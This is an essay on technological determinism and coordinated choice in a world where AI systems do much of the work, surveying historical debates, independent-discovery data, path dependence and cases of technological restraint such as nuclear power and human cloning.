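# Technological determinism and coordinated choice in a world run largely by AI systems

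## What does it mean to say that technology fixes the future?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic, largely shapes society, or both. Historians, economists and sociologists have debated it since the nineteenth century, mostly in relation to mills, railways and power stations, and artificial intelligence has revived the debate. Some people think the future follows from what technology makes possible and what competition rewards. They expect AI to take over most work and many decisions because it performs well and because anyone who declines to use it will fall behind competitors. Others think people can steer the future by agreeing on what to build, permit and use.

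The belief that technological development is inevitable has effects whether or not it is true. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often described the technology's development as unavoidable. Senator Blumenthal drew on the same idea to argue that attempts to pause or curb AI were unfeasible. A forecast is more likely to come true when the people who could prevent the outcome believe it, which is a reason to define the forecast precisely.

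### Three claims about the steam engine

People who say that technology fixes the future usually combine three claims. The adoption claim is that someone will eventually build whatever is feasible and useful, where "feasible" means physically possible and achievable with knowledge and resources that a society could acquire. The shaping claim is that the technologies a society uses determine how it is organised. The inevitability claim is that no one could have changed the outcome.

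Even if the adoption claim is true of the steam engine, and every society able to build steam-mills and profit from them would have done so, the shaping claim does not follow. As the economist Robert Heilbroner pointed out in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the Soviet Union called itself socialist but ran its factories on much the same technical base as the capitalist countries.

The shaping claim could hold even if the adoption claim is false. Without a market economy to reward the manufacturers who later developed it, steam power might have remained a curiosity, as it was in antiquity when Hero of Alexandria made a steam-driven toy. But once a mill did run on steam, its workers had to come to the factory and work while the engine was running.

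An outcome can be inevitable without either of the other two. Suppose the growth of markets and private property made industrial capitalism unavoidable, and the steam engine was one of its products. Then nobody could have prevented the outcome, but the engine did not determine it. Or suppose a guild kept steam power out of a country and was too strong for any reformer to overcome. Then it would have been inevitable that the country lacked a useful machine.

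Many people would accept both adoption and shaping, but the two together don't imply inevitability. In 1844 the British Parliament debated a Factory Bill to restrict the labour of women and children. Sir James Graham, putting the factory owners' case, argued that a shorter day would clash with the rate at which machinery lost its value, depress wages and prove fatal in competition with foreign manufacturers. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg recounts in *Democratic Rationalization* that the regulators won, children left the factories and became learners, and they later entered work with skills that the designers of machinery came to take for granted. Steam power had spread and still set the rhythm of the mill, but Parliament had changed who worked there and for how long. Inevitability requires the further premise that people have no control over what counts as useful, or over which of several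 feasible machines they build, and much of the debate has been about that premise.

### From the hand-mill to the bicycle

Marx wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. In *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection of essays by historians, Smith (1994) says the modern debate starts from that remark.

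Heilbroner divided the remark into the questions of whether technology advances in a fixed sequence and how it affects social relations. He cautiously answered yes to the first, because no society can build steam-mills before it has the necessary knowledge and metalworking. He argued that a technology affects social relations by requiring a certain kind of workforce and a certain kind of supervision. Late medieval craftsmen could work at home and at different times of year, while the steam-mill needed semi-skilled operatives on a strict timetable. The amount of supervision needed also increases as production becomes more complex.

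Neither channel determines ownership or government. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written about the industrial manager instead of the industrial capitalist. He expected the computer to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but he could not say whether they would work under capitalists or commissars. He called this position "soft determinism", borrowing the phrase from William James.

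Heilbroner also tied determinism to a particular period of history. He argued that technology comes to resemble an outside force in societies where markets spread inventions more or less automatically while the public agencies that might guide them are still rudimentary. If he is right, the strength of technological determinism depends on institutions that people can build up or neglect.

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner rejected what he called naive technological determinism, the view that technology develops from an internal dynamic alone and then moulds society. One of his cases complicates the word "useful" in the adoption claim. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines at his reaper works in Chicago, at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings than the skilled moulders had, at a higher cost, and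 he abandoned them after three years. He had installed them to destroy the moulders' union, which they had done by then, so efficiency does not explain why he adopted them.

Winner also rejected the view that only the interests behind a machine matter and the machine itself is irrelevant. He argued that some technologies require a particular arrangement of power, as the atomic bomb requires a rigid chain of command under any sort of government. Others are compatible with a particular arrangement but don't require it, as advocates of solar energy believe is true of solar power and local control. For most technologies, a society has the most freedom when it first introduces them. It can decide whether to adopt a technology at all and how to design it, but it loses most of that freedom once equipment, investment and habit have formed around the early decisions. This is a case of path dependence,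 in which early and sometimes accidental steps make later alternatives harder to adopt.

Sociologists soon challenged the very idea of a technical logic. In *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) set out social constructivism, an approach on which the interests and interpretations of social groups help determine what a technology is and which version of it prevails. They illustrated it with the bicycle. According to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, the groups that mattered for the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s included its producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people opposed to cycling. Sportsmen associated the large front wheel with speed, while people who wanted transport associated it with falling. Pinch and Bijker call this openness "interpretative flexibility" and the process that ends it "closure".

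Closure need not come from solving the original problem. Dunlop offered the air tyre as a remedy for vibration, but vibration did not trouble sporting cyclists, and few people liked the tyre. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of notes on this literature, it won because it turned out to be fast.

Feenberg draws the largest conclusion from such cases, that technology is "just another dependent social variable". He divides determinism into two theses, that progress runs along a single track and that social institutions must adapt to the technical base. He uses the bicycle as evidence against the single track. Riders could buy either the high-wheeler or the equal-wheeled "safety" for years, and the high-wheeler was a separate line of design, not a crude early version of the safety. He cites the Factory Bill as evidence against forced adaptation.

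The two cases support a weaker claim. Parliament changed the terms of factory work without bringing back the craftsman's workshop, and by Feenberg's own account regulation made factory labour more intensive. Riders and makers chose between kinds of bicycle. Neither case involves a society rejecting mechanised industry while its rivals adopted it, which is the sort of choice a determinist would call impossible to sustain.

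### Choice at one scale, constraint at another

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, encountered constructivism as a doctoral student at Cornell. In a February 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he recalled that he had wanted to explain large historical trends, but people in his department told him that no one serious believed in technological determinism. In a 2015 article, he tried to defend determinism by treating it as a matter of emphasis. In his account, a theory is more determinist the more it stresses technology's autonomy or its power to shape society, and these two emphases can vary independently.

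Dafoe's typology groups together several different positions. Mid-century writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul come closest to accepting all three claims, since they wrote of "the Machine" or "la technique" as a force that carries people along. Technological momentum is a milder idea, in which large systems gain inertia from sunk costs. A country that has spread its cities out around the car, for example, struggles to return to dense, walkable centres. Technological politics, the easiest position to accept, is the idea that people pursue political ends through design. The planners of the Parisian boulevards did this when they laid out straight streets that helped cavalry reach a riot. On this view technology shapes society, but not inevitably, because people chose to build the boulevards. Dafoe's own theory traces the constraint to economic and military competition, which presses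 others to follow once one group has adopted something advantageous.

Dafoe also proposed that constructivists and determinists can both be right, because they study different scales. Someone who examines a workshop or a few years of negotiation finds competing plans, dead ends and designs that could have gone another way. Someone who examines whole societies over centuries finds patterns that no one planned. Archaeologists find simpler societies the deeper they dig. Germany and Japan returned to their earlier paths of growth less than a decade after the devastation of the Second World War. Farming spread although, on Dafoe's reading of the evidence, it probably left the typical person worse off until the Industrial Revolution. The farming example is the strongest because a trend that people welcomed might be the sum of what they were all trying to achieve, but one that harmed most of them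 for thousands of years needs another explanation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises Dafoe's answer as the claim that competition constrains outcomes at the large scale even if everyone is locally free to make uncompetitive choices for a while.

This reconciliation works only if the effects of small choices fade over time. If Winner is right that early commitments become hard to reverse, a few people's decisions in one decade can shape the following century, and the detailed history is then part of the large pattern. Dafoe suspects that many claims of path dependence are overstated. The timescale also need not be centuries. On Dafoe's theory, the constraint comes from repeated rounds of competition and imitation, so a technology that sped those up would shorten the time that local choices could last.

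The same dispute has resumed over AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them in running these. He calls the scenarios technologically determinist because they include feedback that reinforces the trend but leave out feedback that would hinder it, such as organised opposition and open conflict. He credits determinists with taking hard physical constraints seriously. His historical cases give good reason to expect resistance to AI, but they are weaker evidence that resistance would change the long-run result, which is what Dafoe and the constructivists disagree about.

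### Caused choices and coordinated choices

Determinism in physics is the thesis that the complete state of the universe at one moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. It could be true without settling the dispute about technology. Suppose that upbringing, party and conscience caused every vote that Parliament ever cast on factory labour. The votes still made a difference, because more children would have stayed in the mills if the votes had gone the other way. Anyone who makes the inevitability claim has to deny this and hold that the same result would have arrived by another route however people had voted, even if their choices were entirely free.

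Choices often have no effect because one party makes them alone. A mill owner in 1844 who sent the children home would have paid adult wages while his rivals did not, and would probably have lost business to them. A law binding every British mill removed that disadvantage at home, but not the foreign competition that Graham feared. Coordinated choice means that several parties jointly settle on an outcome and keep to it, when each acting alone would produce a different one. Laws, treaties and industry standards can all coordinate choices in this way.

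Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) explain in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* why the long-run future might depend on coordination. Without it, each actor must spend some of its resources on staying economically and militarily competitive or lose out, which leaves less to spend on the world it would prefer. The disagreement about steering technology is therefore mainly about what groups can agree on and enforce, and only a little about whether individuals are free.

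### What "a world run largely by AI systems" means

In a world run largely by AI systems, those systems do most of the work in economies and governments, including research, software, logistics and administration. They also make many of the decisions, such as which supplier to use, whom to hire or lend to, how to divide a budget, how to enforce a rule and how to respond to a military threat. People could still keep every formal power they have today. They could own the companies, elect the parliament, sign the laws and hold the legal right to switch off any system.

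No sharp line separates such a world from the present one. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, describes decision authority as a continuum. Older software mostly made recommendations, while newer AI agents also start and carry out tasks. Delegation is most influential when it lets an agent coordinate the activities of many parties. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) divides authority by type of action, with separate permissions to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect and stop. For example, a tax office could let AI systems propose and execute routine assessments while officials kept the power to approve large penalties and halt the whole programme.

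Powers that people hold on paper may give them little control. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the final signature. A minister who picks one of three budgets drafted by an AI system may therefore have only formal authority. For the signature to matter, the reviewer needs enough information, skill and time to judge the proposal, and must be able to refuse it in practice, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming ceremonial, as *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns, and the person who signs may take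 the blame for results that he or she could not meaningfully control.

Real authority of this kind would weaken an old constructivist reply to writers who described technology as an agent. In Dafoe's retelling, the reply was that anyone who looks closely at how a decision was made finds only people making it. But an AI system that drafts the options and carries out the decision takes part in it. If the system acts faithfully for the people who deployed it, it extends their choices. If it does not, a history of the decision that mentioned only human interests and meanings would leave out one of the participants.

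## Would any civilisation develop the same technologies?

If technology develops by its own logic, societies that never meet should invent much the same things, and the early death of a particular inventor should matter little. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They hold that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the broad course of civilisation, so people will invent much the same things, in a similar order and by similar means, whatever anyone chooses now.

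Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join it. They gain if engineers believe that full automation is coming anyway. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that people who really thought an outcome inevitable wouldn't need to recruit for it. The objection fails because Barnett and colleagues think people can hasten or delay the outcome, but not prevent it. Drago has an interest too, since he co-founded another company, Workshop Labs, and wants developers to build AI that assists workers. The motive Barnett and colleagues have is a reason to check their evidence, which comes mostly from the history of invention.

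### Aluminium, telephones and the Aztecs

Inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have built a telescope before people learned to grind lenses, or lit a house with electricity before people learned to generate it. Players of strategy games know this structure as a "tech tree", in which each discovery unlocks others. Barnett and colleagues argue from this that people discover the tree but cannot choose its shape.

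Independent inventors often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a preliminary notice for an almost identical design, on the same day, 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate from the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

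Societies that develop separately can also arrive at similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed independently for more than 10,000 years. Yet both irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities in grids around plazas, used currency and the concept of zero, and lived under a monarch with a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to how vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes.

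The comparison with Spain is weaker than it looks, because the essay lists similarities without counting differences. Several items on the list are also broad enough to hide large differences, since a pyramid and a cathedral both count as monumental stone architecture. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the things that distant civilisations invented independently, but Drago notes that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and never on carts, although the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Historians often explain this by the lack of draught animals. Drago replies that a wheelbarrow doesn't need an animal, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry packs. He doesn't show that carts would have outperformed porters on that terrain, so the wheel may have been less useful there than it seems to us. But if so, the efficient solution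 depends on local conditions, and a society can know an idea for centuries without putting it to its best-known use.

### How often do people make the same discovery?

A list of coincidences can't show how common they are. Ideally one would rerun history and compare the results. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, takes this thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Researchers can't do that, but they can count how often people duplicate each other's work, and Matt Clancy collected the results in a separate review, *How common is independent discovery?*

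The oldest study Clancy covers is Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63% said that someone else had published their result first at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Assuming that respondents were on average halfway through their current projects, Clancy estimates the risk at about 2.5% per project.

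Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a way to observe duplicate discoveries directly in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. They must upload each finished model to a shared database, usually before anyone else can see it. Hill explained to Kellogg Insight (2025) that the records therefore show when two teams deposited the same discovery without knowing about each other. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

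Patent records show a far lower rate of duplicate invention. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to whoever had invented first, and the patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed the same invention. Even if all 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014 involved true duplicates, they would amount to about 0.02% of the successful applications from the period.

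Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long an idea would go unpublished if its discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea in a given year is *p*, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. With *p* at 2% to 3%, this is between 54% and 67%. So most ordinary findings would probably go unpublished for at least two decades.

However, most ordinary findings have little effect on history. In Hill and Stein's data, the protein with the most submissions had almost fifty times as many as the median protein, and researchers could largely tell in advance which proteins would matter. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the probability that it stays undiscovered for twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy chose the 10% figure as an illustration, and no study has measured the actual chance.

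Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, searched the histories of about 190 important inventions for other people who had tried something similar. The inventions date from 1800 to 1970 and come from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He found at least one other workable description or serious attempt for 105 of them (55%). More than one inventor succeeded or came close for 72 (38%). The rates varied little between decades or between fields such as chemistry and electronics.

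Potter's criteria were generous. He counted Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a device like the transistor, although Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of his day. He also had to guess in many cases whether one inventor had known about another's work. But his method misses people who would have made an invention later but stopped when they heard that someone else already had. Even the stricter 38% is more than ten times the rate for proteins, which supports Clancy's conclusion that the main lines of technological development are robust but the finer details are not.

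Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. Potter's sample includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and its overall rate of multiple discovery is still high. But he did not count them separately from inventions that people wanted all along, so his figures don't show how often more than one person made this kind of discovery.

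### Shared knowledge

Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for making aluminium in 1886. If Hall had died in 1885, Héroult would still have found it, and aluminium would have become cheap at about the same time. But neither man could have found it if chemists had never learned to separate compounds with electric current. The coincidence shows that the invention was likely once people had that knowledge and a reason to want the metal, but not that they were bound to acquire the knowledge.

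In most famous cases of simultaneous invention, the inventors shared a scientific culture. Potter suggests that once people understood electricity, many of them thought of using it to send signals, produce motion or make light. They drew on the same materials and techniques, so they tended to reach similar solutions. Bell and Gray both worked on the telephone within one scientific culture, so their case doesn't show what a different culture would have produced.

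War and politics have occasionally split that culture in two. In a study that Clancy reviews, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger examined the First World War, which delayed the delivery of enemy journals by more than a year and largely ended joint conferences. Scientists cited recent work from the other side 85% less than before the war. The researchers also compared the titles of papers and found that the two camps' topics moved further apart each year until the war ended. If both sides had been heading for the same discoveries anyway, their topics should have stayed close.

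The Cold War kept Soviet and American mathematicians apart for longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up areas of mathematics in Moscow that American mathematicians neglected. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that mathematicians there had worked extensively on such problems.

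These cases show that one side can miss a discovery for decades even when it is within reach, but they don't show that isolation leads to a different kind of science. Clancy points out that the influx of Soviet results had no clear effect on the overall quality of mathematics, perhaps because the most important ideas had already crossed the Iron Curtain or had appeared on both sides. He proposes taking the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never left the country and checking how many had an American equivalent. That would come close to testing whether the trunk is as robust as he thinks.

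### Civilisations that took other paths

Premodern societies were separated for longer. In *No True Scotland* (2026), Matthijs Maas collects cases in which societies did without supposedly essential technologies or solved problems in unfamiliar ways. Cahokia, in North America, became a large and hierarchical society without a writing system. Navigators in the Marshall Islands used charts made of sticks to memorise the sea. The Indus Valley civilisation had cities, trade and a script, but it was much more egalitarian than the early states of its time, which counts against the idea that complex societies must end up with kings and nobles.

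A determinist can reply that these were not really technological civilisations. Maas answers by asking what would qualify a society as one. If it must have monumental buildings, roads and a standing army, then it is circular to find that all civilisations converged on these things. If the test is what has survived, it favours societies that built in stone. In the second century the Kushan rulers built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were taller than almost anything in Rome, but fire destroyed them completely. Resilience can't be the test either, because states with advanced technology sometimes fell to rivals without it.

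The most serious version of the reply is that only the industrial revolution made technological change systematic. Heilbroner linked determinism to market societies in 1967, and later argued that the effects of technical change were more contingent before capitalism because no "economic force field" guided them. Maas responds that agrarian societies innovated too, and that historians still disagree about what caused industrialisation. If accessible coal caused it, few earlier inventions were essential, whereas if the printing press did, only the press and what it depended on were.

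Maas's response establishes that premodern cases are evidence, but it gives less guidance on how heavily to weigh them. He accepts that recent societies are better guides to the present. Cahokia shows that a complex society can function without writing when its neighbours also lack it, but on Dafoe's account of competition, it could not have held out for long against literate rivals.

The Aztecs have the same limitation as evidence for determinism. AI researchers around the world read the same papers and buy similar chips, so AI is not developing separately in an isolated society, as technology did in Aztec Mexico. A single connected civilisation is likely to find the obvious ideas quickly because so many people are looking for them. But if it settles on a poor design early, there is no separate society to show it a better one.

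### How an early lead can decide the winner

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained in a 1989 paper how accidents can decide which of two competing technologies wins. In his model, technologies A and B do the same job. Half of the potential users prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive one at a time in random order. Each adoption makes that technology more valuable to the next person, for example because suppliers gain experience or more compatible products appear, an effect economists call increasing returns to adoption.

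Suppose each user initially values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 1 to its value. Six people might then choose as follows.

| Arrival | Leans towards | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | Total users of A | Total users of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A | 2 | 1 |
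| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 5 | 1 |

The sixth person prefers B but chooses A because A has more users. Once either technology leads by three, everyone who arrives later will choose it, whatever their taste. If each new arrival is equally likely to prefer A or B, it takes nine adoptions on average to reach that lead, and each technology is equally likely to win. Without increasing returns, people would keep following their own tastes and the two would share the market about equally. Path dependence in this model therefore comes from the rewards to joining a majority. Where those are absent, the effects of early accidents fade, as Dafoe expects.

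The winning technology can also be the worse one. If each adoption of B adds 1.5 instead of 1, the same six people still make the same choices, and A still wins. Once 99 of the first hundred people have adopted A, the next person who leans towards A gets a value of 109 from it. If all hundred had chosen B, that person would have got 158 from B. Everyone would gain if they all moved to B together, but nobody gains by moving alone, so only a coordinated choice would move them to B.

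Arthur's basic model leaves out some ways to avoid lock-in. A company that owned B might give it away to the first few hundred users, or buyers might look ahead and wait for the better technology. Economists therefore disagree about how often lock-in to a clearly worse design happens in practice, and much of their debate is about the QWERTY keyboard.

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY prevailed because typists learned it and employers bought machines to match their skills. He cited US Navy experiments with a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s, in which the gains from switching repaid the cost of retraining typists within days. In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined that evidence and found that the Navy study had poor controls and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in it. A better-controlled government test in 1956 found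 no case for retraining. Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that QWERTY had faced real competition from other keyboards in its early years.

Liebowitz and Margolis were right that QWERTY is poor evidence of a serious mistake, because nobody has shown that the Dvorak layout is much better. QWERTY is still a case of path dependence, since a layout chosen for early typewriters survives on machines that have none of their moving parts. But it isn't evidence that the world often gets stuck with a seriously inferior technology.

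*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) mentions cases with higher stakes. Combustion-engine cars overtook cleaner steam and electric cars. Early military demand led the nuclear industry to settle on light-water reactors, which were less suitable for civilian power. The return of electric cars suggests that a society can leave such a path, but their return took about a century.

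### Existence, order, timing and design

The evidence for inevitability is strongest for the existence of major technologies. Important problems attract many inventors, and several often succeed. Clancy adds that nature has a limited number of basic regularities, which people can discover by many routes, and that human inventors can survey the possibilities far better than evolution. He expects the major paradigms to turn up eventually in any history where technology keeps improving. Machines that can do most intellectual work probably belong in this group, because the demand for them is enormous and no single person or laboratory was essential to the idea. But technology keeps improving only while the society that supports the research survives. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged correctly that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. If he had reported it as a real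 attack, there might have been a nuclear war, and the AI industry might never have developed.

Dependencies between inventions restrict their order less than a technology tree suggests. If a sword and a shield both require iron, iron must come first, but either the sword or the shield can come next. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, writing in *Asterisk*, has mapped more than 1,550 historical technologies and about 1,700 links between them. His map is incomplete, but a network with so few links allows a vast number of sequences. The hourglass, for instance, seems to have appeared a few decades after the mechanical clock. In AI, developers needed powerful chips before they could train large models. But as Drago argues, no such dependency requires tools for attacking computer networks to arrive before tools for defending them, and their order depends on what people fund.

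Timing varies even more. Hourglasses need blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East could make about 1,300 years before the earliest evidence of an hourglass. According to Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, the components of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before Charles Townes combined them. Crawford (2022) partly explains such delays by noting that an invention needs a market as well as technical feasibility. Even so, these cases contradict the claim that technologies routinely appear soon after they become possible.

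The two-year gap before GPT-4 looks short because Barnett and colleagues measure it from when enough computing power became available, which was the last requirement to be met. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, researchers had introduced many of the key concepts of deep learning, which trains layered networks of artificial neurons on large amounts of data. They then had to wait for hardware, an important part of which came from chips that companies had developed for video games. Drago adds that Google chose to publish the research behind today's language models and that OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return. He concludes that such choices brought general AI forward by decades. That figure is a guess, since other companies might soon have done the same, but it is easy to imagine a delay of several years without those choices.

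Design is the most open to choice, though often only for a while. Klinger and colleagues argue that deep learning benefited from increasing returns like those in Arthur's model. Once it had suitable chips, it attracted investment in data and computing infrastructure, which made it more attractive than other methods. They sorted AI papers by topic and found that the variety of research had stopped growing, and that work involving private companies was narrower than academic work. Deep learning may still have been the best option, but it is hard to tell because researchers never gave the alternatives comparable resources. Governments that adopt AI for administration will face a smaller version of the same problem. An agency can still require fairly cheaply that its systems give reasons an official can check, but adding that requirement will become expensive once the agency has built its records,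 software and staff training around systems that don't.

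## Have societies refused or redirected technologies that worked?

Important inventions usually occur to several people, so a society that wants to do without one has to refuse it rather than count on nobody thinking of it. Technological restraint is a decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology that people could build or use, and history contains many apparent cases. How strongly these cases count against determinism depends on what the people involved gave up and whether the technology would have served them well.

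### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, who gathered the premodern cases of Cahokia and the Indus Valley, also surveyed modern technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. In *Paths Untaken* (2022) he describes Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which was never built, and an early Soviet internet that a committee cancelled. In online comments, Maas put the full list at about 160 candidates and said many needed further analysis. He rated each one himself on how strong the restraint was and how well the case would apply to advanced AI.

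His list is broad enough to include delays in which no society weighed up a technology and turned it down. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had seen the opportunity. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Both delays resemble the long wait for the hourglass.

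Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, used a narrower definition. The organisation's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking others and searching earlier writing, then investigated the promising ones. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, lists three completed investigations: nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the planet, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Several more familiar examples, including CFCs and the genetic engineering of humans, remained on its list of plausible cases in October 2023.

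Neither collection can show how often societies refuse useful technologies, because Maas and Heninger both searched for refusals and did not count adoptions. Maas suspects that the true number of refusals is higher than his list suggests, because people are less likely to remember cancelled projects than the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed.

Heninger's colleague Rick Korzekwa raised a different doubt in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). The three technologies Heninger investigated could have been worth hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars to society, but it is unclear who could have collected that money. Faster vaccine trials during the Covid pandemic, for example, might have saved many thousands of lives without earning Pfizer much more. If most of the benefit would have gone to the public, companies had less incentive to pursue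 these technologies than their total value suggests.

### Refused, or simply worse?

A sceptic can say that many of these technologies failed on their merits. Ewan Morrison (2025), in an essay for UnHerd, gives London's electric taxis as an example of a technology that people gave up after adopting it. The taxis appeared in 1897, and station staff could swap their batteries in minutes with hydraulic lifts. Maas also lists the electric car, noting that it once matched petrol cars' share of the American market. He attributes its decline to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring.

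The electric car's decline is poor evidence of restraint, because buyers had good practical reasons to choose petrol. People who wanted to go touring largely wanted range, and petrol stores far more energy than a battery of the same weight. Outside the cities, there was often nowhere to recharge. Fashion may also have hastened the decline.

Nuclear power is harder to classify. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton, in *New Nuclear Responsibility*, blame its disappointments in the United States on delays, cost overruns, and persistent problems such as safety and toxic waste. An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that such critics mistake problems that arose from one century's technology and politics for permanent features of nuclear energy.

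One way to distinguish a refused technology from a bad one is to see how it performed where people allowed it. France produces about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and South Korea has built reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. Electric cars had no comparable success in any country in 1910. The comparison is imperfect because a technology can also perform badly when nobody has invested in improving it, but it makes nuclear power a much stronger example of restraint than electric cars.

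### Nuclear power and human cloning

Heninger's case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes how reactor construction ended in the United States although no legislature voted to end it nationwide. Protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and local campaigns grew into national organisations. Federal regulators then repeatedly tightened the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors from the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much. After 1978, no utility began a reactor that it later finished until 2013, when work started on two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Heninger could not tell whether activists had intended to price reactors out of the market or whether regulators had no reason to care about cost.

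He estimated the loss by supposing that nuclear power under better rules replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year. At $20 per megawatt-hour, the switch would save $16 billion a year, about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. It would also prevent roughly 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the country would save little money and about 2,000 lives. Most of the benefit would therefore have gone to people breathing cleaner air, and a utility can't charge them for it.

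No company secretly broke the restraint on nuclear power, since a power station is hard to hide. But the restraint has weakened now that AI companies urgently need electricity and can pay for it. Jamison (2026), in *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, reports that some of the largest technology firms have suddenly embraced nuclear energy. A presidential order in May 2025 directed the regulator to limit design changes during construction, but Pielke notes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that a later administration could reverse this unless Congress makes it law. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises such measures for loosening long-established safety rules to serve AI companies.

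Human cloning became a practical question in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Dozens of countries outlawed reproductive cloning, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. The United States never passed a federal ban, so much of the enforcement has come from medical regulators and scientists who would shun a colleague who tried it. Nearly thirty years later, no one has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. The company Clonaid announced one in 2002 but never offered proof.

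Restraint on human cloning has lasted, but it was easy because few people gave up anything they badly wanted. A couple who can't conceive can usually try other treatments, and a government that cloned a gifted scientist would have to wait decades for the child to grow up. The procedure was also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a similar success rate in humans would have meant many failed pregnancies.

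### CFCs and biological weapons

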